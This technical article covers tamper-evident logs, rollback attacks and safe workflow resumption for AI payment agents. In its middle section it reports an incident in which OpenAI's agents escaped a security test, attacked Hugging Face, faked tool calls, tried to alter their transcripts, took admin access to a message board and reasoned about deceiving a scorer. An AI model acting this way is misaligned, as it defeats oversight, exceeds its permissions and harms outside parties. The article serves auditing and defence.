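A payments agent may record far fewer than one event per second. If it writes 20 records a day, a batch of 100 takes five days to fill, and an intruder could rewrite the newest payments during that time. Such an agent should anchor every payment as it happens, which would cost less than five cents a day at the assumed rollup fee. A busier agent can close each batch at a set size or age, whichever comes first.

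The window also grows if the blockchain is unavailable, because the agent continues to act while its anchors are delayed. An operator can also deliberately hold back the day's anchor while deciding whether to change anything. Readers can agree on a schedule and treat a late anchor as a warning, but then somebody has to check that the anchors arrive on time.

### An old checkpoint that passes every check

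Suppose the harness saves a checkpoint after paying A. The checkpoint lists B and C as unpaid and records the log's length (one record), its newest hash (7c1e) and the day's spending ($500). The harness then pays B and C. That night, an intruder who can write to the storage but has no keys restores the earlier checkpoint and the log as it was when that checkpoint was saved.

The harness restarts, and its checks pass. The authentication tag is valid because the harness made it, and the log's length and hash match the checkpoint. The agent then pays B and C again, sending out another $2,000. The circuit breaker doesn't trip, because the old checkpoint also restored its earlier count. The counter now reads $2,500, but the company has paid $4,500. The intruder could restore the checkpoint a second time and push the true total past a $5,000 limit with the counter still at $2,500.

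Security researchers call this a rollback attack. Parno, Lorch and colleagues define it in *Memoir* as supplying an old snapshot that is internally consistent and cryptographically sound. An administrator who restores the wrong backup can cause the same damage by accident. Some agent frameworks also offer a rewind feature that an attacker can abuse without touching the storage.

To recognise an old checkpoint, the harness needs a fact that the intruder cannot put back along with the files. A monotonic counter, which can go up but never down, provides one:

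1. Before saving a checkpoint, the harness raises the counter, for example from 2 to 3.
2. It writes the number 3 into the checkpoint and computes the authentication tag over the whole.
3. After a restart, it checks the tag and compares the number in the checkpoint with the counter.
4. If the checkpoint contains 1 and the counter reads 3, the harness refuses to continue.

The intruder cannot relabel the old checkpoint as number 3, because the tag covers the number.

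If a crash occurs between steps 1 and 2, however, the counter reads 3 but the newest checkpoint on disk contains 2, so the harness will reject that checkpoint forever. *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (2017) notes that the protected program cannot distinguish this crash from an attack and may flag an honest server as malicious. If the harness accepted a checkpoint that is one step behind, an attacker could cause a crash after every payment and return to the state before the payment.

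Memoir, a system from Microsoft Research and Carnegie Mellon, solves this by replacing the count with a running hash of all requests so far. Protected memory holds the current value:

summaryₙ = H(summaryₙ₋₁, requestₙ)

After a crash, the software may give the protected program the previous snapshot and the last request. The protected program hashes the two together, and if the result equals the stored summary, it carries out that request again. It rejects any other request. Since the program is deterministic, repeating the request gives the same result, so an attacker gains nothing.

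An agent's harness would have to adapt this idea, because a language model may produce a different tool call the second time. The harness could save the model's tool call first and treat it as the request, so that a restart reuses the saved call. That would keep the content of the call the same, but the bank could still receive it twice and would need a way to recognise the duplicate.

The counter has to be kept somewhere the intruder cannot reset it. Security chips have often been poor at this. Parno and colleagues found that the specification for the TPM, a chip built into many computers, required the chip to support only one counter increment every five seconds. Intel's SGX, which isolates a program in a protected part of the processor, once offered counters as well. *ROTE* (Matetic, Ahmed and colleagues, 2017) measured 80 to 250 milliseconds per increment and found that the memory wore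 out after about a million writes, or about two years at one increment per minute. Anyone who removed a battery from the machine could also delete the counters.

ROTE keeps the counter on a group of machines that protect one another. Before accepting a new state, the program sends its new count to the others, and after a restart it retrieves the latest value from them. ROTE needs n = f + 2u + 1 machines to tolerate f compromised by an attacker and u unreachable, so tolerating one of each takes four machines. On a fast local network, an update added only 1 to 2 milliseconds. According to *CRISP* (2024), which describes another system for protecting stored data against rollback, such counter services are too complex for wide adoption.

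Matetic and colleagues show that an attacker can defeat ROTE only by resetting every participating machine to its initial state. That would be hard for an intruder but easy for a company that owns all the machines. If the company itself might cheat, someone else must own at least some of them.

A payments workflow can use a simpler counter, because it makes few payments and can wait for a network reply after each one. The accounting firm from the earlier example already holds the pair "3, e05d". Before resuming, the harness requests the latest pair and rejects any checkpoint that describes a shorter log. This works only if the harness makes the request and waits for the reply, so it protects the company from an intruder who gains access to its storage. A company that wants to resume from an old checkpoint can remove the check, although the witness will notice that the next deposit conflicts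 with the previous one.

### Dapr's signed histories and halo-record's witness

Developers can already use some of these protections in open-source software. Dapr, a runtime for distributed applications, recovers workflows by replaying them. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), an industry body for open-source infrastructure, announced signed workflow histories as a new feature of Dapr 1.18 in *Bringing attestation, provenance, and tamper-evident execution history to workflows and AI agents* (2026).

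Dapr's *Workflow history signing* describes a helper process that runs beside the application and signs the workflow's history. After each step of a workflow, the helper hashes the new events, each prefixed with its length. It combines the result with the hash of the previous signature, signs the combination and saves everything in one transaction. Whenever Dapr loads the workflow, it checks every signature from the beginning. It also discards any result for a task that the signed history never scheduled, so an intruder cannot simply insert "payment of D succeeded".

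If a check on a running workflow fails, Dapr marks the workflow as failed and keeps the suspect history for investigators. Signing is a preview feature and is off by default. Once it is turned on, workflows that started without signatures will not load. The default root certificate expires after a year, and if the administrator replaces it with one built on a new key, workflows signed under the old certificate also fail.

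Dapr's signatures prevent an intruder who can write to the database but lacks the signing key from forging the history. The operator runs the service that issues the keys, so an outsider still has to trust the operator. The design also appears open to rollback. The history, signatures, certificates and record counts are all in the same database, and none of the documented checks compares them with a value held elsewhere. If an intruder restored a complete copy from last week, it should therefore pass every check. An operator could reduce this risk by sending the hash of the newest signature to a witness after every payment and comparing the database with the witness's hash before resuming.

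In contrast, the small Python package *halo-record* has no signing keys but includes a witness. It writes each of an agent's actions as a record in canonical JSON and chains the records with SHA-256, so anyone can verify the log without a secret. An operator could still rebuild the chain, so one command sends the record count and newest hash to the witness, and another checks the log against those stored values.

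Anyone can run the witness, including the company that runs the agent, but a customer has no reason to trust a witness which that company controls. Help Net Security's *Halo-record* reports that the package's developer, Brian Kuan, plans to fund the project by selling a hosted witness. He told the site in August 2026 that most users were still engineers and security researchers trying it out, so little is known about how the witness performs in a real dispute.

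A witness can show that a record it has already counted is missing, but it cannot detect an action that the agent took without writing a record, because the count and the hash would stay the same. The project therefore claims too much when it presents the witness as proof of completeness.

### Actions that nobody recorded

Suppose the agent pays $900 to a company owned by an employee, and the harness leaves the payment out of the log. The log then contains the same three records, with the same signatures and anchors, as it would if the payment had never happened. Any check of the submitted records must therefore give the same answer in both cases. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* uses this to prove that no such check can establish that the agent took no actions beyond those recorded.

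Disproving a claim takes much less evidence than confirming it. If the company says the agent never exceeded its permissions, three thousand authentic records of harmless actions would not confirm this, but one authenticated record of a payment outside those permissions would refute it, provided the auditor also has a complete list of the permissions granted.

The agent itself may try to falsify the record. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* describes the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a security test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, documented agents trying to fake, edit or delete parts of their transcripts, and a few demonstrations of faked tool calls succeeded. Anchoring a transcript after it has been falsified would only preserve the false version.

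One remedy is to move the recording to points that the agent has to pass through. *HANSARD* (2026), a proposed architecture for investigating agent systems, puts recorders at five such points, including calls to the model and calls to tools. Each recorder numbers the events on its channel in order. If somebody later removes tool call 41, the log jumps from 40 to 42 and the gap is visible. This works only if the recorder assigns the numbers before anyone can interfere, and only for channels that have a recorder.

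The operator still controls the recorder and could install a modified version that skips certain payments and numbers the rest without gaps. Bindschaedler and colleagues, whose own recorder has the same limitation, suggest running the gateway for tool calls in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that the machine's administrator cannot inspect or alter. The processor hashes the program and signs the result. An outsider can then compare the signed hash with that of a published version to confirm that the gateway runs the published code. This is called remote attestation.

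With an attested gateway, the supplier has to trust the processor's manufacturer and whoever reviewed the published code, but no longer has to trust that the company left the recorder switched on. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave this idea to future work, so their experiment doesn't show how well such a gateway would perform.

The gateway would also need to be the agent's only way to reach the bank. If the bank password is in a file that the agent can read, the agent can send a payment without going through the gateway. The company should release the password only to a program with the correct measurement. The gateway also needs an outside counter, because its saved state is on the company's disk and the company could restore an older copy. An employee who pays the supplier through the bank's website bypasses all of this, and that payment will appear only on the bank's statement.

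## What must the record contain for an investigator or auditor?

Suppose invoice A turns out to be fake, and the company's auditor wants to know why the agent paid it. The log records the payment as "A, $500, paid". The chain verifies and its newest hash matches the accounting firm's anchor, but the record doesn't show who requested or approved the payment, or which account received the money.

Even a fuller record would not prove that the payment was proper, though a good one lets the auditor find the step that failed. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* points out that a company can faithfully document a control that it designed or applied badly.

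### What to record about invoice A

To explain the payment, an investigator needs the answers to eight questions. The values below are invented.

| Question | Entry for invoice A |
|---|---|
| Who delegated the task? | Accounts clerk J. Ortiz, who told the payment agent to settle this week's invoices |
| Which inputs did the agent use? | Hashes of invoice A, the supplier's email and the full prompt |
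| Which code ran? | Identifiers for the exact harness, model and tool definitions |
| What did the agent propose? | Pay $500 to account 4471, reference A |
| Which rule allowed it? | Payment policy, version 7: one manager must approve any payment under $1,000 |
| Who approved it? | Manager M. Chen at 10:02, with a signature over the hash of the proposal |
| What ran? | A request at 10:03 to pay $500 to account 4471, reference A |
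| What changed? | The bank accepted the payment as transaction 88213 |

The proposal and the request need separate entries because they can differ. Chen might approve a payment to account 4471, and a bug or a manipulated agent might then send the money to account 9920. A field that contains only "approved: yes" would look the same whichever account received the money. If Chen signs the hash of the exact proposal, a program can hash the request in the same canonical form and find the mismatch.

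The record must identify the version of the rule that was in force, because policies change. If the company lowers the limit to $400 in August, an auditor who looks up the current policy in October will wrongly conclude that a $500 payment in July broke it. The record must also show which circuit breaker limits and other safeguards were in force at the time. METR's list of what an incident investigation should establish includes which models were involved and which safeguards were active, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

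The record of who delegated a task is easily lost when agents pass work to one another. If a purchasing agent hands the invoice to a payment agent, the payment agent's log may list only the purchasing agent. The record of each handover should refer to the previous one so that an investigator can follow the chain back to Ortiz.

If the harness crashes after sending the request, the last entry stays empty. An investigator can then see that the payment may not have gone through and ask the bank. The hashes in the second row are useless on their own, so the company also has to keep the invoice, the email and the prompt.

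Recording every step in this detail would take a lot of resources and collect a lot of private information. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes*, a position paper without experiments, proposes sorting events by risk. Routine messages go into periodic Merkle batches, while approvals, outside tool calls, permission changes and policy exceptions may be anchored immediately. For invoice A, the harness could batch the step in which the agent reads the invoice, but immediately anchor Chen's approval and the payment.

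### Reconstructing the Hugging Face intrusion

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents shows how hard it is to reconstruct an attack without preparation. In *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, Hugging Face counts 17,613 actions between 9 and 13 July, grouped into about 6,280 clusters. Reading the actions at one per minute, without a break, would take 12 days. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), AI agents analysed the log in hours, a task that would usually take days.

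The count covers only what Hugging Face could recover. Hugging Face said it rebuilt the actions from the agent's logs on a code sandbox, an isolated environment the agent had used (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*). Brian Kuan, the developer of *halo-record*, notes that the company retrieved only some of the agent's logs.

Those logs did not settle the question of delegation. When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, it had more than 17,000 recorded events but did not know which model was behind them. OpenAI's *Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes how the two companies linked the attack to OpenAI on 20 July. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials and that an OpenAI hostname had appeared in its own investigation.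 Each company needed the other's records to establish what had happened.

The investigators who then worked at OpenAI had far more material, and it had gaps too. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts of agent runs and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged on an improvised message board. The report describes several problems with these records:

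- The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct them within the available time and computing budget. METR estimated them and checked its method against exact times for 20 tool calls.
- Most transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, partly because containers had been reset. An unknown share also ended early.
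- Over 7% of the transcripts contained faked tool calls, in which the agent had substituted a different command for the one it appeared to run. Those METR found were small tests and easy to spot.
- OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a day after agents had gained administrator access to the system that held it. METR thought it unlikely that agents had materially altered the messages but could not rule it out.

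To estimate how much was missing, METR took a random sample of 100 messages from the board and looked for the action that had written each one. It concluded that the agents in its collection had produced well over 95% of the board's activity, and that the transcripts contained a bit over 90% of it. An auditor of a payments agent could use the same method by sampling payments from the bank statement and looking for the matching records.

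OpenAI reports that none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors read. METR did not find a successful edit to a stored transcript either, but could not rule one out. Depositing a hash of the message board with an outsider on 13 July would have let METR check whether anyone changed the messages in the following week.

The faked tool calls are a reason to take the "What ran?" entry from the component that carries out the request rather than from the agent's account of its actions.

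According to OpenAI's report, many of the company's research workloads shared a credential for an internal software repository that the agents turned into a message board. A log that identifies callers only by such a credential cannot distinguish one agent from another. METR had to trace messages back to individual runs, and found that nine of 30 randomly sampled runs had received assignments originating with a single coordinating agent.

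The investigators also had too much text to read. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse the transcripts. Its agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, missed a large amount of data in one case and invented differences between two datasets in another. Fixed fields for the approver, the rule and the request would let auditors answer many of their questions with an ordinary program, without relying on a model to interpret the record.

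### Why the model's reasoning is usually missing

The record for invoice A doesn't include the model's reasoning, the text that many models write before they choose an action. Developers often treat this text as a trade secret. METR's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, to protect its intellectual property, so METR paraphrased others. The commentary *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* criticises OpenAI's own report for containing essentially no verbatim reasoning. A company that rents a model often receives only a summary of its reasoning, so it has no raw reasoning to store.

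Size and privacy are further obstacles. Many of the transcripts METR reviewed ran to millions of tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. The agent's reasoning can also repeat names and account numbers from its inputs in places where a filter will miss them.

Without a record of the agent's reasoning, an investigator has to guess why it acted. Hugging Face worked from the recorded actions and believed that the agent wanted to steal the solutions to a security test. METR could read the agents' reasoning and concluded that they seemed mainly interested in how the test's automated scorer worked. The difference affects the remedy, because better protection for the solutions would not have removed that interest in the scorer.

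OpenAI found that its models were highly explicit in their reasoning about trying to deceive the scorer. It also estimates, with hindsight, that its current system for monitoring reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

For invoice A, the stored inputs might show that the agent had read an email announcing a new bank account. The recorded reasoning might show whether the agent relied on that email or took the account number from elsewhere. An investigator would still need to check the reasoning against the agent's actions, because a model's written explanation can differ from what determined its choice.

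### What the law and standards require

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires systems classed as high-risk to allow the automatic recording of events throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs it controls for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period, and Article 26 places a similar duty on the organisation that uses the system.

These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. An agent that only pays supplier invoices probably falls into neither group.

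Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires logs but does not mention tamper evidence. *EU AI Act Article 12 Compliance for Agentic AI Systems*, a page promoting AgentLair's product, claims that high-risk systems must record tamper-evident logs. In a blog post, AgentLair (2026) concedes that Article 12 does not explicitly say so, but argues that the requirement follows from the Act's articles on cybersecurity and serious incidents. The argument is reasonable, since a regulator can't rely on a log that its owner could have rewritten, but it is one vendor's interpretation.

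Incident reporting deadlines add time pressure. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* cites a general limit of 15 days for reporting serious incidents under the AI Act. Under NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, covered organisations must send an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours and a notification within 72 hours. An organisation that needs weeks to reconstruct its agent's actions will have little to include in the warning or the notification.

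*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a common log format with mandatory fields for the agent's identity, action type, outcome and trust level. The format links canonical JSON records with SHA-256 hashes, but digital signatures are optional. An operator can therefore follow the format and still recompute the whole chain without detection, unless someone else keeps an anchor. The document is an individual's Internet-Draft, last revised on 19 August 2026, and the IETF has not adopted it as a standard.

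AIUC-1 is a voluntary standard for AI agents. myctrl.tools' *Log model activity*, a third-party copy of one of its controls, marks logging as mandatory and suggests a screenshot of the logging code or configuration as typical evidence. A screenshot would show that logging was switched on, but not that the log is complete. The copy lists three items under the control, but AERF (2026), a draft format for signed records of agent actions, paraphrases an item 4 that requires logs to be tamper-evident and independently verifiable. Kuan also describes tamper-evident logging as an AIUC-1 requirement, though he has a financial interest, since he hopes to fund his free package with a paid witness service. A company seeking certification should check the current official text to see whether item 4 is compulsory.

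| Text | Force | Does it require logs? | Does it require tamper evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Binding on high-risk systems from December 2027 or August 2028 | Yes | Not explicitly |
| *Agent Audit Trail* | Individual draft | Yes | Hash chain yes, signatures optional |
| AIUC-1, logging control | Voluntary standard | Yes | Yes, according to AERF and Kuan |

### Records that must stay and data that must go

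Suppose the supplier of invoice A is a self-employed electrician. Her name and bank account are personal data, as is the name of the manager who approved the payment. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people demand that a company erase their data in certain circumstances, for instance when the company no longer needs it. If the company deletes the electrician's details from record 1, the log no longer matches the accounting firm's anchor, so a lawful erasure would look like tampering.

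The usual answer is to keep personal data out of the chain:

1. The harness encrypts the electrician's details with a random key used for nothing else.
2. It stores the encrypted text in a separate database and the key in a third place.
3. It puts a hash of the encrypted text into the log.
4. When the company has to erase the details, it destroys the key and deletes the encrypted text.

Destroying the key, which engineers call crypto-shredding, doesn't change the log, so the chain and its anchors still verify. Before the key is destroyed, an auditor can decrypt the details and confirm that they belong to the record.

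The hash should cover the encrypted text. If it covered the plain details, somebody with a list of the company's suppliers could guess them and check each guess against the hash, as with the leaves of a Merkle tree. Redacting the details before they enter the log also helps, but automatic redaction is imperfect. For example, halo-record looks for common formats of personal data and secrets, and may miss an unusual one.

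Crypto-shredding may still not meet the law's requirements. The GDPR does not mention destroying keys as a form of erasure. Under its Recital 26, information is personal data if someone could identify the person by means they are reasonably likely to use. A forgotten copy of the key in a backup would make the electrician's details readable again. The other fields can identify people too, since the bank can link transaction 88213 to her account and the approval still names Chen. A company could replace the names with random identifiers and store the list that links the two outside the log, but the identifiers are still personal data as long as that list exists.

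The GDPR also lets a company refuse to erase data that it needs to meet a legal obligation or defend a legal claim. Tax law commonly requires businesses to keep invoices for years, so the company could often keep the record of the payment at least until that period ends. The exceptions are less likely to cover a private remark in the electrician's email that the harness copied into the prompt. Starting a new chain each year makes it easier to delete a whole year's log once the company no longer has a reason to keep it.

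A dishonest company could also destroy the key to the fake invoice and claim that a privacy request required it. To make this harder, the harness should record every key destruction, with the reason, a reference to the request and the identity of whoever authorised it, and anchor that record immediately.

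## What may run again when a workflow resumes?

The record that auditors use to find out what happened also lets a restarted harness decide what to do next. Suppose the bank has paid invoice A and the harness has received the bank's answer, but the process crashes before it sends the payment for invoice B. The new process should continue with B. Software can achieve this by restoring a snapshot of the workflow's state, replaying the workflow's code against recorded results, or restoring the program's exact position.

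### Restoring a snapshot

How much runs again depends on when the harness last saved a snapshot, a copy of the workflow's state. If it saves one after every payment, the agent continues with B. If it saves one only after all three payments, the agent starts the batch again and pays A a second time.

Agent frameworks, the software libraries developers use to build agents, save a workflow's state at different moments. LangGraph arranges a workflow as a graph of steps called nodes and, according to *Safe to Resume?*, saves the state after each round of nodes. CrewAI saves after each task by default. Strands Agents marks two points in each cycle of the agent's loop, one after the model has answered and one after all the requested tools have finished. If the model requests all three payments in one answer, a crash between A and B falls between those points, so the component that runs the tools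 has to keep track of which payments it made.

LangChain, which develops LangGraph, explains in its *Durable execution* documentation that a resumed workflow starts again at the beginning of the interrupted node, not at the line of code where it stopped. A node that pays A, B and C in turn would therefore pay A again, even if it had already done so before the interruption. LangChain tells developers to wrap each payment in a separate "task", so that the resumed node can read A's saved result instead of repeating the payment.

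The developer also chooses how promptly LangGraph saves. In "exit" mode, it saves only when the run ends, fails or pauses for a person, so a crash between A and B loses everything since the run began. "Async" mode saves in the background while the next step runs, so a crash can happen before the save finishes. "Sync" mode finishes each save before the next step starts. This is slower, but the delay hardly matters for a payments agent.

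### Replaying the code

AWS's *Determinism during replay* documents a durable execution service from Amazon's cloud division. The developer puts each outside action into a "step", and the service saves what the step returns. With such a service, the invoice agent would recover like this:

1. The program starts from the top with the original list of invoices.
2. It reaches the model call that chose A and receives the model's saved answer.
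3. It reaches the payment of A and receives the bank's saved answer.
4. It reaches a model call with no saved answer, so it asks the model what to do next and goes on to pay B.

This works only if the second run reaches the same steps in the same order as the first. Vanlightly (2025) separates a program's control flow, the code that decides what happens next, from its side effects. The control flow must be deterministic, so that the same inputs and step results always lead to the same path. The side effects must be safe to repeat, because a step that crashes before saving its result will run again.

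Model calls break this rule. If a replay called the model again and got C instead of A, the program would try to pay C, but the next saved result would be from paying A. Software that matches results by position would then treat C as paid. The harness must therefore save every model answer it acts on and reuse that answer during replay.

A replay can also take a different path because the clock has moved on. Suppose the workflow pays invoices right away if it runs before noon, and otherwise queues them for the next day. It pays invoice A at 11:58, crashes and restarts at 12:03. The replay takes the afternoon branch, where it may look for the results of steps that never ran. AWS advises reading the clock inside a step and branching on the saved reading. The same applies to settings that might change between the two runs, such as the limit above which a payment needs approval.

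Random values matter most when the program uses them to identify payments. If the program generates an identifier for the payment of A outside a step, a replay generates a new one. If the crash came after the bank received the request but before the harness saved the bank's answer, the harness would send the payment again under the new identifier. The bank could not then recognise it as a repeat. Generating the identifier in its own step before the payment keeps it the same on replay.

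Replay can also corrupt a circuit breaker's counter. If the code inside the payment step adds $500 to a running total kept outside the step, the total is correct on the first run. The replay skips that code, so the total stays at zero and the breaker later allows $500 too much spending. AWS advises developers to return values from the step and update outside variables in the code around it, which runs every time.

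Temporal's *LangGraph integration* is a pre-release plug-in that runs LangGraph workflows on a replay engine. Developers must decide what to record for each node. Each node runs either inside the workflow, where its code must be deterministic, or as an "activity" with its own timeout and retry rules. A node that calls a model should run as an activity.

### Restoring the exact position

A replay takes longer as the history grows, because the program has to go through every earlier step. The alternative is to save the point the program has reached in the code and the variables it still needs.

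E2B, a service that runs agents in isolated cloud environments, can do this for a whole environment. It briefly pauses the environment and copies its files and memory, including any running programs. Developers can start several new environments from one copy. If E2B made the copy just before the payment of A, each new environment would pay A.

*Durable execution without history replay* (Abdelrahman, 2026) describes a prototype that saves only the program's continuation, the state it needs to carry on from a given point. It does this at set points, such as after a completed payment. After the crash between A and B, the program would resume just after A.

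In Abdelrahman's test, recovery took 0.6 to 0.9 milliseconds whether the program had passed ten such points or 1,000. Replay on Temporal took about 61 milliseconds with ten and 1.7 seconds with 1,000. The test used only about 4 kilobytes of live state and left out the time to start a new worker process. Abdelrahman is also building a product on the prototype. Even if these results are accurate, saving 1.7 seconds would matter little to a payments agent that crashes once a week.

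The table shows what happens after the crash between A and B, assuming the harness saved A's result wherever the method calls for it.

| Method | Code that runs again | Is A paid again? |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot after every payment | None before B | No |
| Snapshot after each batch | The whole batch | Yes |
| Replay | All the workflow code outside finished steps | No |
| Exact position, saved after every payment | None before B | No |

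If the process crashes after the bank has paid A but before the harness saves the result, all four methods send the payment again unless the bank can recognise the repeat. The methods also differ in whether they reuse the model's last answer. An agent that asks the model again may get a different request to send.

### Code that changes during a wait

A workflow that waits over a weekend may resume under new code. Suppose the agent has paid supplier A and is waiting for the manager to approve the payment to supplier B. Meanwhile, the company deploys a version that checks each supplier for fraud before paying. When the engine replays the workflow, the new code reaches the fraud check for A first, but the saved result at that position is from the payment. The engine might stop with an error, or it might use the bank's answer as the result of the fraud check.

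Snapshots can fail too. The new code may expect a field that the old state lacks, or the node where the workflow stopped may no longer exist. A saved position depends even more closely on the program that produced it, and Abdelrahman lists versioning among the unsolved problems.

CloudWeGo's *Eino*, the manual for another agent framework, tells developers to keep the graph identical when they resume a workflow. CloudWeGo offers a separate branch for checkpoints from before version 0.3.26, which it did not merge into the main version because checkpoints are usually short-lived. The stock-ordering agent in *Long-horizon agents and durable execution* would be an exception, since it waits three weeks for a delivery.

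The safest remedy is to let each workflow finish under the code that started it, and to keep the old version available until no workflow needs it. Alternatively, the new code can read a version number from the workflow's record and take the old path for old workflows. Neither helps if the old code has a security hole. The company then has to either convert the waiting checkpoints, or cancel those workflows and work out what they have already paid.

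### Six properties of a safe resume

Developers who move a workflow from one framework to another may not know which steps the new one will repeat. *Resume Means Resume* (Khan, 2026) proposes six properties that would settle this. The preprint uses "interrupt" to mean a pause for outside input, such as Chen's approval. It also considers forks, which are new branches deliberately started from an old checkpoint, for example to see what would have happened if Chen had rejected B.

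- Prefix continuation: recovery continues from the last recorded state, or from an identical state rebuilt from the records. After the payment of A, the recovered workflow should show $500 spent and B next in line.
- Effect exactly-once: no crash, pause or resume makes a step's effect happen twice on the same branch. The supplier of A receives $500, however often the harness restarts.
- Fork determinism: a fork follows the answer given for that fork. If Chen first approved B and the fork supplies a rejection, the new branch doesn't pay B.
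- Checkpoint validity: the framework refuses to save a state that breaks its declared format. If the amount of B must be a number and a step returns an empty value, the save fails with an error.
- Consume-once: an approval counts once, and delivering it again has no effect. If Chen double-clicks "approve", the supplier of B still receives one payment.
- Recovery determinism: identical records always lead to the same decisions about what to skip and what to repeat. Two servers that load the log after the payment of A should both start with B.

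A framework that never resumed a workflow would satisfy all six, because nothing would run twice. Khan therefore adds a requirement that workflows eventually finish. The preprint also requires the framework to let callers mark a request as a fork.

### Telling a repeat from a fork

Consume-once and fork determinism make opposite demands on a second answer to the same approval. Khan proves that no system can meet both demands if requests carry no mark that distinguishes a repeat from a fork. In the invoice example, Chen has approved B, the workflow has used the approval, and the bank has paid $1,200. A second message now arrives for the same checkpoint and also says "approved". It could have come about in two ways:

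1. The network delivered Chen's message twice. Consume-once requires the system to do nothing.
2. A developer wants a new branch from that checkpoint with the same answer. Fork determinism requires the system to start the branch and carry out its payment once.

Everything the system can observe is the same in both cases, including its saved state, the message, all earlier traffic and the clock. A system that follows fixed rules must therefore respond the same way in both, so it will be wrong in one case.

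Choosing at random doesn't help. If the system starts a new branch with probability p, it is right about the fork with probability p and about the repeat with probability at most 1 − p. These probabilities add up to at most 1, so the system is wrong at least half the time in at least one of the two cases.

The proof doesn't apply if the request carries a distinguishing mark, such as a request number or an explicit fork flag, if duplicates cannot occur, or if the system forbids forks that repeat an earlier answer. A different answer doesn't reliably indicate a fork, since two managers might have responded to the same approval request.

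Some software already supplies such a mark. DBOS, a durable execution engine, has a separate command for forking a workflow from a recorded step, and its messages can carry an identifier that exposes duplicates. AG-UI's *interrupt resume*, a draft protocol for connecting agents to user interfaces, requires each answer to name an interrupt from the most recent interrupted run. This excludes late answers to older approvals, but the name alone can't distinguish a repeated answer from the original, because both name the same interrupt.

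### The formal model

Khan used TLA+, a mathematical language for specifying how a system may behave, to describe a workflow that satisfies the six properties. A program called TLC then checked every state that the description allows. The smallest version has three tasks, an approval before the second task and two possible answers. TLC found 59 distinct states and no violation. It also found no violation in a version with ten tasks and 7.4 million states. A separate machine-checked proof covers workflows of any length.

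Khan then switched on one fault at a time to see what each kind breaks. When the fault made recovery restart from the first task, TLC found a violation within four states: task 1 runs, the process crashes, recovery begins again and task 1 runs a second time.

Khan also found that satisfying five of the properties does not guarantee the sixth. There is one partial exception, which is that if every effect happens at most once, an approved payment cannot happen twice. But the workflow could still accept Chen's approval twice and reuse the first payment's result, in which case the bank statement would be correct but the approval record would be false.

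All of this shows that a system can have the six properties together. Whether LangGraph or CrewAI has them is a matter for testing.

### Tests on five frameworks

The tests use simple Python steps in place of a language model, so a model's varying answers cannot affect the results. They mainly measure how often each effect happens, and for the central results Khan kept this count in a database outside the framework. Some crashes were ordinary program errors. In others, Khan had the operating system kill the process, which gives the program no chance to clean up. The table gives the main results for the versions Khan installed in mid-July 2026.

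| Framework | Completed work after a restore | Different answer to an old approval | State in an invalid format |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.9 | Repeated after a crash, but not after an approval | Ignored | Saved without warning |
| CrewAI 1.15.2 | Repeated | Not tested | Not tested |
| LlamaIndex Workflows 2.22.2 | Depends on the pattern used | Followed | Rejected |
| pydantic-graph 1.107.1 | Workflow could not resume after a crash inside a step | Not tested | Rejected |
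| AutoGen AgentChat 0.7.5 | Not repeated | Not tested | Rejected on loading |

LangGraph repeated a finished task after a crash even though it had saved the task's result. Khan killed the process after each of the five save operations in a two-task workflow, and completed work ran again in all four cases where the workflow was unfinished. According to Khan, this contradicts the statement in LangGraph's documentation that successful nodes do not run again. On this evidence, wrapping the payment of A in a task keeps it from running again after a pause for approval, but not after a crash.

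According to its documentation, CrewAI also resumes workflows without repeating completed work. In Khan's test, CrewAI saved a checkpoint after the first step of a workflow finished, and then the second step failed. After restoring the checkpoint, CrewAI ran the first step again. The workflow's own total was still correct because CrewAI had rebuilt it from the starting values, so only the count kept outside the workflow showed that the step had run twice. If the first step had charged a customer's card, the customer would have paid twice while the workflow's state looked correct.

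*Safe to Resume?* says that CrewAI skips tasks that the checkpoint marks as complete. This account and Khan's may concern different features. Khan tested "flows", which run a developer's code in a set order, but had not yet tested "crews", in which agents work through a list of tasks.

LlamaIndex Workflows repeated work only in a pattern where its documentation warns developers to expect this. It repeated nothing when there were separate steps before and after the approval. After a crash in the middle of a step, pydantic-graph could not load the file it had saved, so it paid nobody twice but left the workflow unfinished. Version 2 of pydantic-graph no longer includes the feature that saves workflows.

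To test forks, Khan answered a LangGraph approval with "true", returned to the same checkpoint and answered "false". LangGraph returned the result for "true" again in all five releases tested, from 1.0.5 to 1.2.9. Khan repeated the test with two Claude models driving the agent, and gave an edited decision as the second answer. In all 80 runs, the tool acted again on the old decision. In the invoice example, reopening Chen's approval of B and changing it to a rejection would trigger another payment of $1,200.

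LangGraph saves the second answer but continues to use the first. This rule makes an accidental repeat harmless, but it also prevents a fork from taking a new answer. Before running four further tests, Khan recorded the results predicted by a model of the rule, and all four predictions were correct.

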